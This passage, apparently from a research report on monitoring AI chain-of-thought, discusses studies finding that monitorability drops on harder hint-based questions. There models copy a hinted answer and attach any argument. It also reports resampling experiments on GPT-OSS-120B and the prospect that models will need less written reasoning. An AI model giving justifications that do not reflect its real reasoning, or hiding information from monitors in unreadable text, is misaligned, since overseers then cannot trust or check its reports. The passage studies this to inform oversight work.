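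Xiong and colleagues found the opposite in hint-based tests, where monitorability was consistently lower on harder questions. The two findings may be compatible, because copying a hint doesn't require a long calculation. If a question is too hard for the model but comes with a hint, the model can produce the hinted answer in one pass and accompany it with any argument. The model needs the chain only if it actually solves the problem. Even then, the text may contain the necessary information in an unreadable form.

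Even on difficult questions, a particular chain may not matter much. Anwar and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B continue from successive points in its own chains and measured how the chance of reaching the original answer changed. On the graduate-level science questions, only 42% of chains contained a passage that changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. In the other 58%, the model may have settled on its answer early, built up to it in many small steps, or been able to reach it by several lines of reasoning.

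Fewer tasks may also require a chain of thought as models improve. Anwar and colleagues write that recent frontier models can do more without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring it.
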